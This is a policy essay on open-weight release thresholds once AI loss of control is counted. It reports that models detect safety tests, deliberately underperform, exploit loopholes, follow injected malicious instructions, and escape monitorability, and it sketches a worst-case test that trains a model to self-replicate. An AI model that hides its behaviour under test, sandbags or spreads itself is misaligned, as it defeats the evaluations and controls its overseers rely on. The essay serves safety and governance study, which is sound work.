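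The best evidence of a speed-up above 1.5 times is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's internal data about training, computing power and unreleased models, and on interviews with staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

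If capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for more than half of the added speed, AI alone has raised the pace to more than 1.5 times the old one. At the low end of METR's range, the figure may be only about 1.15. METR measured overall progress, whereas Greenblatt's threshold is for algorithmic progress. If better algorithms and more computing power each normally supply half of overall progress, algorithms would have to improve twice as fast to make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. The models Anthropic uses internally have therefore probably passed Greenblatt's threshold.

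Outsiders cannot check this well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

None of these figures is for an open-weight model, and they are hard to apply to one because a speed-up depends on who uses the model and how much computing power they have. Anthropic can give its models to expert researchers and run them on a great deal of computing power, whereas a university group with twenty rented chips might gain very little from the same weights. The gain also depends on what the group used before. A company that already has a good open model would gain only from the improvement in the new one. To apply a 1.5-fold threshold to a release, an assessor would have to decide whose research to consider and which existing tools to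 compare the model with. The most cautious choice would be a well-funded developer without access to the best closed models.

A model could also pass this threshold while being poor at working alone. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In August, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that leading agents performed poorly on research without a well-defined goal, though it left open whether this would hold back automated AI development. When people supply the judgement, a model can greatly speed up research without being able to direct a project, so Greenblatt's two thresholds need separate tests.

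### Why tendencies are harder to test than abilities

A single success proves that a model has an ability, but no number of well-behaved runs can prove that it lacks a harmful tendency. These runs are even weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warned in February that this had become more common, and OpenAI has since reported the same about its newer models (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). A model can recognise a test from unrealistic data or tool responses.

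In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have been sure, and its behavior may not have changed, but testers are left with very little evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. In 500 test runs, a model with the same rate would raise the possibility in about 480, leaving 20. If it behaved well in all 20, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves less than about 14% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Even that conclusion assumes that the model always mentions its suspicions.

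A model that recognizes a test can also distort measurements of its ability. AISI has found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, although by the end of 2025 it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. A model that cheats by using a loophole can instead score well on a task it cannot do.

Testers can look for other evidence, such as a model's written reasoning, but this evidence is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

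Mistakes in a pre-deployment audit matter more for open-weight models. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. After publishing weights, a developer depends on each operator to monitor the model and investigate incidents.

The audit also covers only the released version, but further training can change a model's tendencies, sometimes by accident. Other people can influence an agent's behaviour without retraining it. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that agents built on the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task.

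Testing a model's tendencies is still worthwhile because many operators will use the model as released, and a bad result would be a good reason to delay release. But a good result isn't enough to support an open release without evidence of what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning.

### A worst-case test for autonomy

OpenAI estimated the worst case for biology and hacking by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, but it left out self-improvement. METR (2025) measured the time horizon of gpt-oss-120b and advised OpenAI on its risk assessment, but the released model's time horizon is not a worst-case estimate. Worst-case tests of autonomy are probably rare at best, given that few developers followed the evaluation practices that Paskov and colleagues proposed.

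A worst-case test for autonomy would be harder than one for biology. OpenAI could train gpt-oss in biology partly on existing questions with known answers. For autonomy, developers would need many long tasks that a computer can score, such as keeping a simulated business solvent for a month or restoring a service after a series of failures. Each attempt takes much longer than answering a question, so training would be slow and expensive. The testers would also need to keep some tasks out of training, or they might only teach the model to pass the test.

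Testers would also have to try different software around the model. A model that loses track of its plan after a day might do much better with a good note-taking system, or as one of several agents that check each other's work. Wallace and colleagues found that improving the surrounding software helped very little with hacking, but keeping track of a plan probably matters more over a month than in a short exercise.

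A big advantage of training the model to pursue the dangerous goal is that it matters much less whether the original model would have chosen to do so, or whether it recognises the test. Training also makes deliberate underperformance harder to sustain, because it rewards the model for succeeding. This can fail if the model never tries a successful approach, because it then never gets the reward, so testers should also show it examples of success.

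Showing that a model rarely succeeds at a task takes many attempts. If a fine-tuned model fails all twenty attempts to keep a copy running, its success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes 299 failures in a row. Even 1% may be too high for an open-weight model, because a thousand attempts by downloaders would then produce about ten successes. A developer could reduce the number of full attempts by measuring how far the model gets in each one, since a model that always fails at the first step is further from success than one that always fails at the last.

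The test would also be dangerous, since its purpose is to create a model that is good at spreading and hard to stop. Even less extreme tests can go wrong. After the incident with Claude Mythos 5, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Before resuming, it tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed how it designs its tests. A worst-case test for autonomy would need at least these precautions, as well as simulated cloud companies and payment systems in place of real ones. The testers would have to guard the fine-tuned weights closely and probably delete them afterwards. The simulation would also make the test less realistic, because a simulated company may be easier or harder to fool than a real one.

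A small developer may not be able to do this safely, which is a reason for a government institute to run the test or provide the facilities. To show how much autonomy the new release adds, the institute could also fine-tune the best existing open model in the same way, which OpenAI did not do.

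## How the release threshold moves when loss of control is counted

A worrying result on a worst-case autonomy test may or may not change the release decision, depending on how the developer combines it with what else it knows about the model. Most of the assessments described so far fit one of two rules, though few state the rule explicitly. Some set a separate limit for each kind of danger, and others add up the harms and compare the total with the benefits.

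### Separate limits

Imagine a scale of general capability from 0 to 100, which a developer's models climb over time. They reach the biology limit at level *b*, the hacking limit at level *c* and the autonomy limit at level *a*. A developer that counts only misuse stops publishing weights at the lower of the two misuse levels:

T = min(*b*, *c*)

A developer that also counts autonomy stops at the lowest of all three:

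T′ = min(*b*, *c*, *a*)

The release threshold is the lowest of the limits, so adding an autonomy limit, *a*, can lower the threshold or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If the other limits are *b* = 60 and *c* = 65, the threshold without *a* is 60. It stays at 60 if *a* = 80 and falls to 50 if *a* = 50.

Filtering the training data can change which limit decides the release. If the developer removes virology and weakens the model's hacking skills, *b* might rise to 90 and *c* to 85. The misuse threshold is then 85, so the lower autonomy limit of 80 decides the release. Even if models normally become dangerous through misuse before they become dangerous on their own, this may not hold for a developer that has worked hard to prevent misuse.

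Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice follow a rule of this kind. The relevant measure, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk a company identifies. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced company rules that covered only misuse, also treats chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control as separate domains.

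The arithmetic assumes that the other limits stay where they were. A company that adds an autonomy limit might relax its biology limit at the same time, which could raise its overall threshold. Separate limits also don't account for combined risk. If a company accepts up to a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe in each of three domains, a model with a 0.9% chance in each would pass, although its combined risk would be about 2.7% (1 − 0.991³).

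### Adding up benefits and harms

Under the other rule, a developer publishes the weights if

V > M + L

where V is the value of the benefits, M is the misuse harm that the release adds, and L is the loss-of-control harm that it adds. V and M are normally positive. L is negative if publication makes a loss of control less likely, for instance by helping outside safety researchers.

Suppose that, at capability level *x*, the benefits of release are worth 2*x* and the added misuse harm is *x*²/30, in invented units. Benefits grow at a constant rate and harm grows at an increasing rate, so release stops being worthwhile above some capability level. The table shows that level under four assumptions about L.

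| Assumption about loss of control | Release threshold |
|---|---|
| Nobody counts it | 60 |
| Publication adds to the risk (L = 0.5*x*) | 45 |
| Publication reduces the risk (L = −0.5*x*) | 75 |
| Publication reduces the risk until models can replicate at level 70, then adds 100 units of harm | 70 |

The last row roughly matches the view in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Counting loss of control raises the threshold from 60 to 70, and the point at which models can replicate then caps it. Greenblatt adds that he might favour publishing even highly capable models if misalignment seemed basically solved. In the example, that would remove the cap, and misuse would stop releases at 75.

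The US Commerce Department weighed benefits against risks in this way in January 2025, when it issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the department explained that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The Trump administration withdrew the controls that May. The word "currently" suggests that officials expected the balance might change, but the quoted sentence includes no threshold for that change.

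An outsider with access to the model can check a separate limit by repeating the test. Nobody can check L this way, because people disagree even about whether it is positive or negative, and a company that wants to publish can choose an optimistic figure. The sum is probably a better account of what matters, but it is a poor rule for a company judging its own model.

### Three invented models

Three hypothetical models show how the assessments differ in practice.

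- *Model A* can help amateurs make biological weapons, but it loses track of any job that lasts more than a few hours.
- *Model B* gives criminals little help, even after fine-tuning, because its developer filtered the training data. However, it can do freelance work online, rent servers with the money, and keep copies of itself running for months without human help.
- *Model C* is dangerous in both ways, but another company published an equally capable open-weight model six months ago.

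No existing open-weight model matches A or B. In the table, the "marginal misuse test" means withholding a model if it adds substantial misuse harm that defences cannot handle. This is one way to turn Kapoor and colleagues' method into a rule. The "autonomy limit" means withholding any model that can sustain itself, whatever else is available. Misuse is not a factor in this second rule.

| Assessment | A: bioweapons help | B: self-sustaining | C: both, but already matched |
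|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal misuse test | Withhold | Publish | Publish |
| Tse and colleagues | Withhold | No clear answer | No clear answer, probably withhold |
| Seger and colleagues | Withhold | No clear answer, probably withhold | No clear answer |
| Autonomy limit | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| Greenblatt | Tolerate publication | Withhold | No clear answer |

Model A would be released only because the autonomy limit is applied alone here. A developer would normally combine that limit with limits on misuse, and would then withhold all three models.

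### Disagreement over the bioweapons model

Nobody listed in the table thinks model A is harmless. Greenblatt expects models like it to kill a great many people, but thinks publishing them probably prevents more deaths later. The others either leave out this later benefit or do not think it justifies the risk.

He would still find it unacceptable for a company to publish such a model without testing it properly and seriously trying to reduce the danger, and he wants outside experts to be free to criticise that work in public. If a company's safety policy rules out publishing models like A, he thinks people should press it to keep its word. But he does not think people should campaign to have the same promise included in policies that other companies are still writing.

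Someone might want to withhold model A mainly to set a precedent for withholding model B. Greenblatt rejects this argument because campaigners would be starting a big fight over something they only half believe in, for a doubtful gain. People who share his estimates of the risks could still disagree with this political judgement, since companies may find it easier to keep withholding dangerous models than to start when the first self-sustaining model arrives.

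There are also options between publishing and withholding. Özcan and colleagues would let vetted researchers download some models that are too dangerous to release publicly. For model A, this would preserve part of the research benefit that Greenblatt values and keep the weights away from most amateurs.

### Disagreement over the self-sustaining model

Whether Model B passes an assessment depends on which dangers the assessment covers. B passes the marginal misuse test because it is of little use to attackers. An analyst could count deliberately setting B loose as misuse, but that would go beyond the method of Kapoor and colleagues, which leaves out takeover scenarios.

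Tse and colleagues would suspend the release if B crossed a red line for loss of control, but their open-weight rules alone would not lead a developer to check whether it had. It is also debatable whether covering its own costs for months would put B over a red line or only a yellow one.

B can self-proliferate, and Seger and colleagues list that ability as dangerous, which suggests withholding B. But all their examples of models too risky to publish involve misuse.

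Greenblatt gives the clearest answer among the three sets of authors. He would tolerate publishing the weapons helper but not the freelancer, which can replicate. The marginal misuse test would allow the freelancer and rule out the weapons helper, although both positions weigh harm against some alternative.

### Disagreement over the matched model

The disagreement about model C is over whether to compare it with models that are already public. If an equally dangerous model is already public, withholding C prevents little misuse, so the marginal misuse test allows publication. An absolute limit still prohibits it, because the other model's release doesn't make C any less dangerous.

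Tse and colleagues use both approaches. They write that a model adds minimal risk if it only copies abilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere", but they also want developers to suspend a release whenever a model crosses a red line, and they make no exception for models that others have already matched. Taken literally, the red-line rule would apply even when a model adds minimal risk. They also ask developers to retest a model after any material change in its training data, training methods or design, so C's developer could not rely on the other company's results.

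The five recommendations from Seger and colleagues do not settle the case. Some of their argument still applies to C, since people could fine-tune it and would be slow to install fixes. But the argument that publication is irreversible is weaker, because the dangerous ability is already public and nobody can take it back.

Greenblatt compares a world with open models at a given capability level to a world without them, so his estimate does not apply directly to a second model at that level. Model C would add few deaths but also little safety research, because researchers already have an equally good model.

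The US export controls of January 2025 also depended on what was already public, because they exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have raised the threshold for control, without anyone having to decide that the higher threshold was safe. A marginal test for open weights raises the release threshold in the same way.

### How much the loss-of-control term would have to be

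Solving the same sum for L gives the value at which the verdict on each model changes. Suppose publishing A or B would bring benefits worth 20,000 lives a year, and publishing C only 3,000, because most users already have a model as good. All figures in the table are invented except A's misuse harm, which is Greenblatt's estimate.

| Model | Benefits (lives a year) | Added misuse deaths | Publish if L is below |
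|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 100,000 | −80,000 |
| B | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| C | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Someone who ignores loss of control sets L at zero, and so withholds A and publishes B and C. The verdict on B would reverse if publishing it raised the yearly chance of a takeover that kills everyone by about 1 in 430,000, and the verdict on A would reverse if publishing it lowered that chance by about 1 in 100,000. No test can detect changes this small, so the verdicts on A and B depend mainly on a guess about how publication affects the chance of a takeover.

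The decision for C is even closer. If C had a 1-in-500 chance of a hidden flaw that its predecessor lacked, and the flaw would kill a million people a year on average, L would be 2,000 and the developer should withhold the weights.

### Reasons that developers have given

Several developers delayed, restricted or withheld weights in 2025 and 2026, and gave at least a short public reason.

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He added that nobody could take the weights back once they were released. He did not name the areas, but the company's worst-case tests covered biology and hacking. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of its hacking capabilities.

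Meta's decisions come closest to involving autonomy. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a policy paper on superintelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough*, he said that Meta would stop releasing its most advanced models to the public because of safety concerns. The paper also reported that Meta's AI had begun, slowly but undeniably, to improve itself without human input. The Tom's Guide article does not say that self-improvement was the reason for holding models back.

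A year later Meta partly reversed course. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported in August that the company would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model built for coding and agentic work. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in its risk framework. The extra training may explain some of the delay.

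Loss of control is one of the framework's three domains, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* says its standards apply to both open and closed releases. Muse Spark Open is therefore a rare case of a developer applying a loss-of-control threshold to an open release. The model passed, so the threshold did not change the decision. This is not surprising, because AllMind AI's summary of Meta's announcement, also titled *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, reports that Meta had already found no evidence that Muse Spark had autonomous abilities that would pose a loss-of-control risk.

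Meta makes this judgement itself. Its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk rate the model before safeguards, and either of them can approve its release afterwards. Under the framework, Meta can deploy a dangerous model once it has put safeguards in place and checked that they work. An open-weight model would need safeguards that downloaders cannot easily remove, so this standard should be much harder to meet. Moving from closed to open release can call for an updated risk report under the framework.

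Meta has kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, cited security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). "Security" could refer to hacking, theft or loss of control. In September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

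### Reasons that governments have given

The most forceful government action concerned closed models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, attributes the controls to the models' hacking abilities. The government had lifted the controls by the time that piece was published on 9 July.

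China has gone further towards restricting weights. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, reports that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options up to barring public release. The dangers it mentions are cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons by malicious people. It also warns that officials cannot yet measure dangerous abilities reliably, so an open model could get past a poorly set limit and spread worldwide.

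*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, August 2026) describes an emerging three-tier policy. Developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. Cheung and Wang attribute Beijing's support for open weights partly to its shortage of computing power and its wish to give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise for. These national benefits would count in favour of release, as medical research and cheaper software do. A government that values national benefits highly would accept more risk before withholding weights.

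The ministry published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies on 16 October. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says the targets include highly ranked models and advanced agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft applies when a company deploys abroad a model that contains restricted technology, but not when foreign customers use the model through an API, a website or an app. The draft therefore separates access that a company can cut off from copies that it cannot, which is the distinction that matters most for loss of control.

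But the ministry did not cite loss of control as the reason. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software autonomously. Autonomy matters here because it would make an attacker's tool more dangerous. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) mentions national security and the protection of core technologies, while Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine. AsiaOne separately mentions Chinese and American efforts on existential risks. The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions and in September set up a dialogue on advanced AI.

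China's draft export controls would not cover technology that open releases have already made public, and they would simplify licensing for open-source exports. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious code when anyone could already download GLM-5.3. Public consultation ran until 15 November. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS reads the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long-standing support for open weights.

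| Decision | Stated reasons | Was loss of control among them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI postpones gpt-oss, July 2025 | More tests in high-risk areas | Not specified |
| US restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking ability | No |
| Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking ability | No |
| Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed, by October 2026 | Security and performance | Not specified |
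| China drafts export controls, October 2026 | National security, misuse, protecting core technology | No, but autonomous malicious software was |

None of these decisions was clearly based on loss of control. Models may reach misuse limits before autonomy limits, in which case an autonomy limit would have made no difference so far. Or few developers may have run demanding autonomy tests on models they planned to publish, so they had no result to act on. The reasons developers have given publicly do not show which explanation is right. Those reasons also come mostly from developers that normally publish weights, because a company that never does has no particular release decision to explain.

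Muse Wonder may provide better evidence. Meta's framework requires the company to publish a report for each new frontier model, open or closed, with the reasoning behind its deployment decision in each risk domain. A full report on Muse Wonder should show whether what Wang meant by security included loss of control.
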